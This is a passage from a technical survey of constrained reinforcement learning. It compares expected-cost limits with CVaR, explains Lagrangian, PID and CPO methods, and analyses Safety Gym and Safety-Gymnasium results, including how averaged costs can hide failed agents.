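Under all of these limits, the agent still maximises average reward. Chow and colleagues call a problem *risk-constrained* if it keeps an expected value as the objective and puts the risk measure in the constraint, and *risk-sensitive* if it optimises a risk measure directly. A CVaR limit on collisions does not distinguish between a delivery robot that earns 10 every day and one that alternates between 0 and 20. An agent that minimises the variance of its earnings can still run people over at a steady rate. The variance constraints described by Wachi and colleagues and by Mannor and Tsitsiklis apply to the reward, and are most naturally used in finance, where gain and loss are the same quantity.

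An old way of optimising risk directly is to minimise the mean of exp(θZ) for some θ > 0. Because exp(a + b) is the product of exp(a) and exp(b), past costs multiply the exponential of every possible future cost by the same factor, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The result depends heavily on θ. Policy B is as bad as a guaranteed cost of about 32 at θ = 0.001, and about 212 at θ = 0.01. Chow and colleagues note that θ is often hard to choose, and few safety engineers could say which value they mean. A customer or a regulator can at least dispute a limit such as "at most 100 on average in the worst 5 per cent of episodes".

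McCarthy and colleagues distinguish the randomness of the environment from the agent's uncertainty about the model, which more data can reduce. They estimate this uncertainty by training several cost critics (learned functions that predict future cost) and measuring how much their predictions differ. A CVaR limit addresses the randomness. If the designer believes that B crashes in 5 per cent of episodes but the true figure is 10 per cent, B's true expected cost is 50 and its true CVaR at level 0.90 is 500. Any limit checked against the wrong model will allow the wrong policies. The robust problem addresses that error by requiring a constraint to hold for every plausible set of transitions, but it still uses averages within each set.

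A CVaR limit also gives some protection against underestimated risks. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention that optimising a coherent risk measure is equivalent to optimising the worst expected value over a family of probability models. For CVaR at level 0.90, the family contains every model in which no kind of episode is more than ten times as likely as the designer assumed. Increasing B's crash probability from 5 to 50 per cent raises its mean cost to 250, which equals its CVaR under the original model. The limit gives no protection against a crash that has zero probability in the designer's model, because multiplying that probability by ten leaves it at zero.

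## Why most model-free methods use the expected cost limit

Despite these weaknesses, *model-free* methods, which improve a policy from sampled experience without building a model of the transitions, usually limit expected total cost. They do this more for ease of learning than for safety. An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected reward, so nearly every technique for learning from rewards also works for costs.

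### How common the formulation is

Wachi and colleagues list representative work under each of their seven formulations and note which methods have an implementation in a shared software library. Counting their entries gives:

| Limit on | Entries | In a shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 22 | 13 |
| Expected unsafe visits | 4 | 0 |
| Joint chance of an unsafe step | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 0 |
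| Almost-sure total cost | 2 | 2 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | 8 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limits | 2 | 0 |

The expected total is by far the most common formulation, with 22 of the 46 entries, or slightly less than half. Unsafe visits are also expected totals, with indicator costs, and including them brings the count to 26, or 57 per cent.

These shares are rough. The list has no CVaR or variance methods, so the expected total would have a smaller share of a complete list. The list also includes methods that aren't model-free. For instance, one of the chance-constrained methods assumes known linear dynamics, and one of the almost-sure methods learns a statistical model of the dynamics. Some of the expected-cost methods use models too, so the share among model-free methods alone could be higher or lower than in the table.

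A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) assume a limit on expected cumulative cost unless they state otherwise, and report that most of the algorithms they discuss handle such a limit. At least seven of the twelve methods in their summary do. However, their survey was meant to cover constrained Markov decision processes, so it was likely to include many methods of this kind.

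Recent papers on adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, such as *CSPO* (2026) and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still write the constraint as J_C(π) − d ≤ 0. This formulation therefore remains in active use, but these papers aren't evidence of how common it is, because the multiplier method developed around limits of this kind. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in the same line of work, departs from this formulation by training a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

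Researchers settled on the expected total for reasons other than its safety guarantees. Wachi and colleagues list 17 expected-cost methods that learn by interacting with the environment. Six of these have a theoretical safety guarantee, and only one of the six has a guarantee that covers training. Seven of the eight listed methods with a fixed almost-sure limit at each step have a guarantee that covers training.

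### What makes an expected cost easy to learn

Let V_C(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. It equals the expected cost of the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows:

V_C(s) = E[ c(s,a) + γ V_C(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman equation* for rewards with c in place of r. Learning algorithms use it to train a cost critic. After each observed step, the algorithm moves the critic's prediction for s towards c + γV_C(s′), so it doesn't have to wait for the episode to end. In the fast and slow example, a policy that goes fast 40 per cent of the time has a true expected cost of 4. If the critic predicts 3, a fast step gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and a slow step gives 2.7. The targets average 3.1, so the prediction rises towards 4. A programmer who has a reward critic can make a cost critic by copying the code and replacing the reward with the cost.

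No such equation holds for CVaR. Suppose a robot moves with equal probability to room A or room B, and A always leads to a cost of 10. If B always leads to a cost of 20, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 10 in A and 20 in B, and it is 20 over both rooms together because the worst half of the runs go through B. If B instead leads to a cost of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the CVaR is still 10 in A and 20 in B, but it is 15 over both rooms. A critic that stores only one CVaR for each state therefore lacks the information to compute the CVaR of the preceding state. The extra state variable for past cost solves this problem, as does learning the whole distribution of costs, but the expected cost requires neither.

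The actor, which is the policy itself, also needs nothing new. Define the *cost advantage* A_C(s,a) as the extra expected cost of taking action a now instead of following the policy. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ:

∇J_C = E[ A_C(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) ] / (1−γ),

where the expectation weights states by their share of discounted visits. The theorem holds for any bounded signal that adds up over steps, so the same recorded episodes give both ∇J_R and ∇J_C. Kushwaha and colleagues write the gradient of the Lagrangian as the difference ∇J_R − λ∇J_C.

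Wachi and colleagues attribute the formulation's popularity to how closely the expected cost matches the expected reward in form. When both signals have the same discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc is V_R − λV_C, so the agent can learn the two values separately and combine them for any λ, including one it has never used. This linearity also made the duality results possible, and Wachi and colleagues say the well-studied theory has led to several algorithms with guarantees. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that risk measures typically break the linear structure and require non-standard methods.

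The mean also uses data more efficiently than the CVaR at level 0.95, because its estimate draws on every episode and not just the worst one in twenty. Suppose that episode costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 25, so that most are low and a few are high. With 100 episodes, the estimated mean has a standard error of 2.5, while the CVaR is about 100 and its estimate has a standard error of about 16. Reducing the CVaR's standard error to 2.5 would take 39 times as many episodes. The relative errors are closer, at 16 per cent for the CVaR and 10 per cent for the mean.

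This advantage largely disappears when the cost comes from rare accidents. If one episode in 1,000 has an accident with a cost of 25,000, the mean is again 25, but about nine in ten batches of 100 episodes contain no accident at all. From such a batch, the agent estimates an expected cost of zero. A limit on the mean is therefore easy to learn when the cost comes from wear, energy use or frequent small collisions, but nearly as hard to learn as a limit on the tail when it comes from rare disasters.

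### A common standard and shared code

These technical reasons existed before researchers agreed on a standard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed one in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. At the time, researchers trained most agents in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. Ray and colleagues expected that agents would have to learn in the real world, because some things, such as human-AI interaction, are hard to simulate. Safety during exploration would then become critical. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for studying it, and supplied Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with baseline results for several constrained algorithms. OpenAI's announcement of the tasks, *Safety Gym* (2019), also offers a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while they learn.

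Ray and colleagues' argument supports separate constraints more strongly than constraints on averages. They say that robots should never injure people while exploring, but a limit above zero on the average cost allows some injuries. Setting d = 0 would express "never", because a non-negative cost averages zero only if it is zero with probability one. But no policy can then have an expected cost below the limit, so the Slater condition fails, and so do the guarantees that rely on a margin. The usual update of the Lagrange multiplier also stops working properly, because J_C − d is never negative and the multiplier can rise but never fall.

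Shared software libraries have since reinforced the preference for expected cost limits. Wachi and colleagues recommend using an algorithm from an established library as the easiest way to solve a safe learning problem. As the table shows, those libraries cover 13 of the 22 expected-cost entries, both of the entries for almost-sure totals, and none of the other 22. Researchers can compare a new expected-cost method with a dozen existing ones in a few days, but to test a new chance-constrained method they may have to implement the competing methods first. The main algorithms came before the libraries, so the libraries can't explain how the preference began, but they help explain why it has lasted. Wachi and colleagues, however, think that limits on single steps are promising in the long run.

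### The Lagrangian actor-critic

The simplest widely used method changes an ordinary actor-critic algorithm in only a few places. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) presents one version.

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. It estimates J_C from the recorded costs and updates the price, λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
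3. It uses a reward critic and a cost critic to compute the two advantages of each recorded action, and combines them as (A_R − λA_C)/(1+λ).
4. It makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, and it trains both critics on the new data.

Step 4 can use any standard policy update. Stooke and colleagues chose proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

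In the fast and slow example, if the policy goes fast 40 per cent of the time, the reward and cost advantages are both 0.6 for going fast and both −0.4 for going slow. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1.5, the combined advantage before rescaling is 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 for fast and −0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for slow, so the agent goes fast less often. With a multiplier of 0.5, the signs reverse and the agent goes fast more often. At the optimal multiplier of 1, both combined advantages are zero and the policy does not change.

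The factor 1/(1+λ) keeps updates to a reasonable size by making the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ), always add up to 1. Without it, the cost part of the gradient would be 99 times as large at λ = 99 as at λ = 1, and one update could wreck the policy. Some earlier methods train a single critic on the combined reward and cost signal. Stooke and colleagues prefer a separate critic for each because λ may change rapidly, and a single critic would have to relearn its predictions each time.

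### Why the price oscillates

A small example shows how updates to the Lagrange multiplier tend to overshoot. The limit is 25 and the optimal multiplier is 1. The policy adjusts gradually: each unit of the multiplier above 1 lowers the expected cost by 20 per iteration, and each unit below 1 raises it by 20. The agent starts with the optimal multiplier but an expected cost of 45, and it uses a step size of η = 0.05. The first update adds 0.05 × (45 − 25) = 1, so the multiplier becomes 2 and the expected cost falls to 25. The limit is now met exactly, so the second update leaves the multiplier at 2. Because this is still above the optimum, the expected cost falls further, to 5. The third update subtracts 1, which returns the multiplier to 1.

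| Iteration | Price, ordinary update | Expected cost | Price, with proportional term | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 2.50 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 0.56 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 1.09 | 29.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 45 | 1.27 | 24.1 |

Under the ordinary update, iteration 6 is the same as iteration 0, so the cycle repeats forever. The expected cost averages exactly 25 over a cycle, but individual policies exceed the limit by as much as 20. The Lagrange multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. Stooke and colleagues identify this as *integral control*, the engineering term for control that reacts to accumulated error. In their experiments, the multiplier lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which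 is characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

Their mathematical account builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. Suppose that a learner with parameters x minimises f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, and that both x and λ change continuously by gradient steps. The parameters then satisfy

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where α is the learning rate of λ. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. The friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. For a constrained Markov decision process, expected reward and expected cost are linear in the occupancy measure and have no curvature there, so it is not surprising that the plain method swings back and forth. (A neural network's parameters are a different set of coordinates, in which there may be some friction.)

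Stooke and colleagues add friction by making the price depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. Engineers call the full scheme *PID control*, for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the increase in J_C since the last iteration, or zero if J_C fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight the three terms. With K_P = K_D = 0, the scheme reduces to the ordinary update with η = K_I.

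The right-hand columns of the table use K_P = 0.025 and K_I = 0.05. The multiplier jumps higher at first, because the violation is large, and drops as soon as the cost is below the limit. Each swing is smaller than the last. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, and this matrix can only add friction.

The derivative term can raise the Lagrange multiplier before a violation happens. If the expected cost rises from 5 to 20 under a limit of 25, the derivative term pushes the multiplier up in response to the increase of 15, while the proportional and integral terms push it down because the cost is still below the limit. The integral term remains necessary because the proportional and derivative terms vanish once the cost settles at the limit. In the small model, where the proportional gain is 0.025, proportional control alone would need a permanent violation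 of 1/0.025 = 40 to hold the multiplier at 1.

Stooke and colleagues found oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the ordinary update of the Lagrange multiplier. A larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster, and eventually removed them, but the agent then earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of K_I while keeping reward high. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises the optimal multiplier tenfold, so every constant in the controller needs retuning. Stooke and colleagues addressed this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

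Other groups have had less success with PID control. *CSPO* notes that it adds constants to tune. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* states that PID control often does no better in practice. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces it with a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are, in form, special cases of this controller. The oscillation is well documented, and researchers were still proposing new remedies six years later, which suggests that none of them works reliably across tasks.

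### Constrained Policy Optimization

With the multiplier method, only the final policy is meant to be feasible. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every policy during training within the limit, at least approximately. To guarantee this, an algorithm has to predict the expected cost of a new policy before the agent tries it.

There is an exact formula for the change in expected cost from a policy π to a policy π′:

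J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1−γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, and the states and actions in the expectation come from the new one. The agent has no data on which states the new policy would visit. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the states that the old policy visited and change only the action probabilities. They prove that the resulting error in the predicted cost is at most

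2γε_C D/(1−γ)².

D is the average difference between the action probabilities of the two policies. ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The approximation is good when the two policies are close.

Each update of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) then solves a *surrogate problem*, built entirely from data on the current policy π_k:

maximise E[ A_R(s,a) ] over policies π,

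subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s,a) ]/(1−γ) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

States come from π_k and actions from π. The last condition defines a *trust region*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is averaged over states, and δ is a small number such as 0.01.

Suppose the agent in the fast and slow example goes fast 20 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of 2. Fast has a cost advantage of 0.8 and slow has −0.2. For a policy that goes fast 40 per cent of the time, the average advantage is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the predicted cost is 2 + 0.2/0.1 = 4, which is the limit. The prediction is correct because the example has only one state, so changing the policy doesn't change which states the agent visits. But a trust region with δ = 0.01 lets the agent increase how often it goes fast only to about 26 per cent in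 one update, so it takes several updates to approach the limit.

### How much a CPO update can exceed the limit

In larger problems the prediction can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1−γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the possible excess is 1.3 when γ = 0.9 and 140 when γ = 0.99. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100 when γ = 0.99, so the bound is uninformative. Very small policy updates would make it informative, since ε_C also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one.

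Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the cost limit d, provided the first policy is. It adds the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost before comparing the total with d. They rejected it for practical use because the error term is so large at discount factors near 1 that each update would barely change the policy.

A neural network adds further approximations. The algorithm replaces the objective and the cost constraint by straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the trust region by a quadratic one. Let g and b be the gradients of the objective and the cost, H the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, and u the change in parameters. The update then maximises gᵀu subject to

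J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀu ≤ 0 and ½uᵀHu ≤ δ.

The dual of this problem has one unknown for each cost limit and one for the trust region, however many parameters the network has. With a single limit, it has a closed-form solution. One of the unknowns is a weight on cost, as in the multiplier method, but CPO recomputes it at every update, so past violations don't accumulate in it and make it overshoot. Finally, a *line search* shortens the step until the surrogate constraint holds on the sampled data.

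Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would be feasible. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the largest allowed step that reduces the cost:

u = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

If the agent in the example went fast 80 per cent of the time, with an expected cost of 8, this *recovery step* would reduce that share to about 74 per cent. The agent would need roughly six steps of this size to get back within the limit, and every policy before the last would violate it.

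The implemented CPO algorithm therefore lacks the guarantee that motivated it. The exact guarantee applies to an update that nobody uses, and the bound applies to exact solutions of the surrogate problem. The program solves a linearised version of that problem with estimated gradients, and its line search checks a predicted cost instead of the true one. Kushwaha and colleagues overstate CPO's safety when they describe it as ensuring that each update is safe. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for it.

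Achiam and colleagues knew about the gap and, in most of their experiments, added a margin by limiting the sum of the original cost and the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A learned model produced that estimate, so in this form the algorithm isn't purely model-free. The margin offset almost all of the approximation error, and even without it the agents nearly met the limit.

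Their experiments also show how computing the Lagrange multiplier afresh can help. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With the ordinary multiplier update, the agent kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixing the multiplier also worked badly, since the robot incurred very high costs at a value of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at 5. This resembles the fast and slow example, where no fixed multiplier leads reliably to the best feasible policy.

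CPO nevertheless did not replace the simpler multiplier method. Stooke and colleagues point out that CPO's line search takes time, and that plain multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' comparison.

### Other families of methods

Four families of methods keep the expected cost limit but change how the agent enforces it. Projection methods, such as projection-based CPO, replace CPO's constrained subproblem with a geometric projection onto the set of policies that meet the limit. Interior-point methods add a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so they typically need a feasible policy to start from. Lyapunov methods maintain a function that bounds future cost and accept only updates that don't increase it. Offline methods learn only from a fixed set of past data, and five of the six in Wachi and colleagues' list limit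 the expected total.

Two other families of methods check individual actions, usually alongside an ordinary learning algorithm. A safety layer adjusts each proposed action as little as possible to keep the predicted next state within bounds. A shield blocks actions that would break a formal rule, such as "never enter this area". Kushwaha and colleagues note that both need extra knowledge, such as a model of the dynamics or a set of states known to be safe, which a model-free method does without.

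### Discounted in training, undiscounted in the results

Stooke et al. and Achiam et al. both define J_C as a discounted total, but people usually set limits for whole episodes, for example "at most 25 collisions per run". In Stooke et al.'s robot experiments, episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The limit applied to the undiscounted cost of an episode, which the controller also used to set the Lagrange multiplier.

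The discounted and undiscounted totals can differ greatly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step. Its total cost over a 1,000-step episode is 25, but its discounted cost is about 2.5. If a designer wanted at most 25 per episode but applied that limit to the discounted total, the agent could incur 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. Published limits and costs are therefore comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

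The mismatch also affects what the agent learns when the Lagrange multiplier responds to the undiscounted total but the cost critic discounts. If costs arrive at a steady rate, one total is a fixed multiple of the other, and the multiplier adjusts to compensate. Delayed costs are harder. Suppose a robot gains a reward of 1 by skipping an inspection, which leads to a cost of 1 some 400 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic weights that cost by only 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, when the robot makes its choice. The undiscounted total includes the cost in full, so the multiplier rises, but it has to reach about 56 before skipping the inspection is no longer worthwhile. At that value, the robot will give up 55 units of reward to avoid one unit of cost on the next step. The agent may therefore satisfy the limit by becoming excessively careful about immediate costs.

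The duality results don't cover this combination either, since the policy and the multiplier no longer optimise the same Lagrangian. A cost discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. At 0.999, the weight after 400 steps is 0.67, and a multiplier of 1.5 is enough to deter the robot from skipping the inspection. But the critic then has to predict costs over about 1,000 steps instead of 100, which makes its estimates noisier. If the designer changes the discount factor for cost but leaves the one for reward at 0.99, the value of the combined signal no longer equals V_R − λV_C, and the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process.

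## What simulated experiments show about the mean and the tail

The practical algorithms don't guarantee that a trained agent meets its cost limit, so researchers train agents on simulated tasks and measure the cost of their episodes. They usually report the average, because the limit applies to the average. The published spreads also give some information about the worst episodes, and some studies train agents under a limit on the tail of the cost distribution.

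### Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, a benchmark Ray and colleagues released in 2019, a robot does a job in a cluttered area. There are three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must first learn to walk. The job is to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the ground that it can drive through), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and job has one version with some unsafe elements and one with many, which makes 18 tasks. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a single safe route.

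The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, even if the robot touches two vases at once, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its total cost lies between 0 and 1,000. The limit on the average undiscounted cost per episode was 25, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5 per cent of steps on average.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, on which CPO builds) ignored the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a Lagrange multiplier, and the fifth algorithm was CPO. For each algorithm and task, they trained three agents from different random seeds, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. They reported the average reward and average cost per episode at the end of training, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over all of training.

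To average over tasks with different scales, they divided each measure by its value for unconstrained PPO on the same task. For the final cost, they divided only the excess over the limit by PPO's excess. For example, if the limit is 25 and PPO's episodes cost 125 on average, PPO's excess is 100, so a violation of 0.59 means an average cost of 25 + 59 = 84.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation at the end | Cost rate over training |
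|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO lost by their rule. They attributed its failure to approximation errors and suspected that these tasks were harder than those in the original CPO experiments. They had also left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in most of those experiments. Bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result, since its first author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the benchmark.

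Results varied a lot between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's reward with almost no constraint violation. With Doggo, it earned 5 per cent, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Unconstrained agents could learn to walk and constrained agents could learn to drive safely, but no constrained agent learned to walk safely.

### Counting the cost of training

An agent that meets the limit only at the end of training may have done a great deal of harm earlier, and the cost rate includes that harm. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode was within the limit of 25. The Lagrangian methods cut PPO's cost rate by about three quarters, which is enough to bring the average training episode within the limit on a task where PPO's episodes cost up to about 100 on average.

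An agent can meet the limit on average and still take many unsafe steps. At 25 unsafe steps per episode, it would take 250,000 over 10 million training steps (10,000 episodes), or 2.5 million over the 100 million steps used for Doggo. Ray and colleagues note that standard model-free methods without a memory of past experience can't reduce this total very far, because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

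The cost rate is an average, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide differences between runs. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. In a very long run, the average can also hide a dangerous beginning. They count every unit of cost, including costs within the limit, because they reason that equal totals usually mean equal harm. Counting only violations would treat a run with a cost of 24 per episode as perfectly safe.

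*CSPO* instead counts the training epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. Training lasts 500 epochs, each with 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. The count starts after the first 30 per cent of training, which excludes the period when an untrained agent first learns what is unsafe. On a Point robot task with goal positions, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in about 112 epochs and the paper's own method in about 66. If both counts cover the last 350 epochs, the shares are 32 and 19 per cent. On a Car task with buttons, PPO-Lagrangian's count was 214, or 61 per cent on the same assumption.

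PPO-Lagrangian also took longer to get back under the limit after its cost rose above it. It needed 5 to 26 epochs on average, depending on the task, while the new method needed 2 to 8. On the Point task, PPO-Lagrangian needed seven epochs, or about 140 episodes. Some of the shorter violations are probably due to chance, since an average over 20 episodes is noisy. The longer ones look more like the result of the Lagrange multiplier responding late.

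### Two studies from 2026

Current studies mostly find smaller violations than in 2019, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and the code have changed. *CSPO* compares twelve methods on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are navigation tasks like those above. In the other five, a simulated body such as a four-legged "ant" earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it moves too fast. Each method trained five agents per task for 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25.

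The new method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, adds a correction to the usual Lagrangian update whenever the policy is over the limit. To a first approximation, the shortest change in the policy's parameters that would remove an excess of g has length g/‖∇g‖. An excess of 10 needs a change of 2 where the gradient has length 5, but 0.5 where it has length 20. The correction is designed to remove a fraction of the excess in this way. In effect, it raises the Lagrange multiplier in proportion to the current violation, as the proportional term in PID control does, but by less where the cost responds sharply to the parameters.

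Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 21.8 at 22.0 | 22.6 at 26.9 | 23.8 at 23.7 |
| Car, goals | 27.7 at 26.8 | 26.7 at 27.4 | 27.1 at 24.0 |
| Point, buttons | 9.1 at 24.1 | 7.0 at 25.0 | 10.2 at 24.4 |
| Ant | 3,134 at 24.3 | 3,056 at 19.6 | 3,232 at 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 at 25.5 | 6,213 at 18.3 | 6,497 at 18.0 |
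| Hopper | 607 at 22.6 | 1,639 at 28.1 | 1,692 at 7.1 |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, but only slightly, with a highest cost of 30.5. CPO's excesses in the table are also small, unlike those in 2019. The new method met the limit on all nine tasks and usually earned the highest reward among the methods that did. It did clearly worse than the PID method on the HalfCheetah task, with a reward of 2,008 compared with 2,798 for the PID method, whose cost was 24.2. The new method's inventors chose what fraction of the excess to remove separately for navigation and movement tasks, which may have given it a small advantage.

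Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, studied *off-policy* methods, which need fewer steps because they store and reuse past experience. They built on two standard off-policy algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, and compared their versions with five existing constrained methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained for one million steps on four tasks and three million on the others.

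Their addition works only during training. For each stored state, the algorithm tries a few dozen small random changes to the policy's action, or fewer on some tasks. It uses the cost critic to predict the future cost of each altered action, and picks a small change that brings the prediction closer to the limit. It then pulls the policy towards the altered action. The strength of this pull grows whenever the algorithm finds a useful correction. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, it doesn't fall once the cost is below the limit.

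Each of five trained agents ran 100 test episodes with a cost limit of 25. Some of the results follow, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | Cost | SAC-SGPC: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 921 | 27.1 ± 36.9 | 2,831 | 1.5 ± 3.1 |
| Hopper | 932 | 17.1 ± 34.1 | 1,121 | 4.0 ± 6.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 | 195.3 ± 389.3 | 2,658 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Point, goals | 20.6 | 21.3 ± 24.4 | 25.6 | 12.6 ± 16.7 |
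| Car, goals | 34.8 | 25.9 ± 25.5 | 31.8 | 13.0 ± 18.5 |
| Point, buttons | 32.6 | 26.9 ± 46.7 | 29.4 | 14.4 ± 19.6 |

Both new versions met the limit on all eight tasks. The five existing off-policy methods met it in 27 of 40 cases, and in eight of the other 13 they exceeded it by less than 3, which is close to the measurement error. The new versions stayed far below the limit, sometimes with no loss of reward and sometimes with a moderate loss. One reason may be that their requirement is stricter. The correction acts whenever the predicted cost from a stored state exceeds 25, whereas the original limit applies only to the expected cost from the start of an episode. This requirement resembles the separate branch limits that Chong and colleagues proposed.

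Liu and colleagues also included CPO, which earned 7.1 on the Point goal task after three million steps. In the other study, CPO earned 22.6 after 10 million steps on what appears to be the same task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods like CPO may need more training, so their comparison shows that the new versions learn faster, but not that CPO would end up worse.

### Failed agents behind an acceptable average

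In the table, the SAC-Lagrangian costs for Hopper and HalfCheetah each have a standard deviation almost exactly twice the mean. If a share p of episodes cost some amount k and the rest cost nothing, the mean is pk and the standard deviation is k√(p(1−p)). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then √((1−p)/p), which equals 2 when p is one fifth. The study tested five agents for equal numbers of episodes, so the figures are consistent with one failed agent and four safe ones.

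The evidence is strong for HalfCheetah. No episode can cost more than 1,000, so with a mean of 195.3 the standard deviation can't exceed 396. The reported 389.3 is so close to this maximum that nearly all episodes must have cost either almost nothing or almost 1,000. One agent seems to have broken the speed limit at nearly every step, while the other four hardly ever did. The rewards fit the same pattern, with about 10,200 for one agent and 1,600 for each of the others. No agent earned close to the average reward of 3,322, which is the highest in its column and printed in bold.

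In that case, the average cost at least shows that there is a problem, but it doesn't for Hopper, where the mean of 17.1 is within the limit. The spread suggests that one agent had a cost of about 85 per episode and the other four had costs of about zero. If so, anyone who trains a single agent by this method has roughly a one in five chance of getting one whose cost is more than three times the limit.

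The average cost over five agents is the expected cost of picking one of them at random and running it. Like the coin-toss policy in the fast and slow example, this mixture can meet the limit even when one of the agents exceeds it. A published average below the limit therefore doesn't show that every agent meets it, and a table would be more useful if it also gave the number of agents that do.

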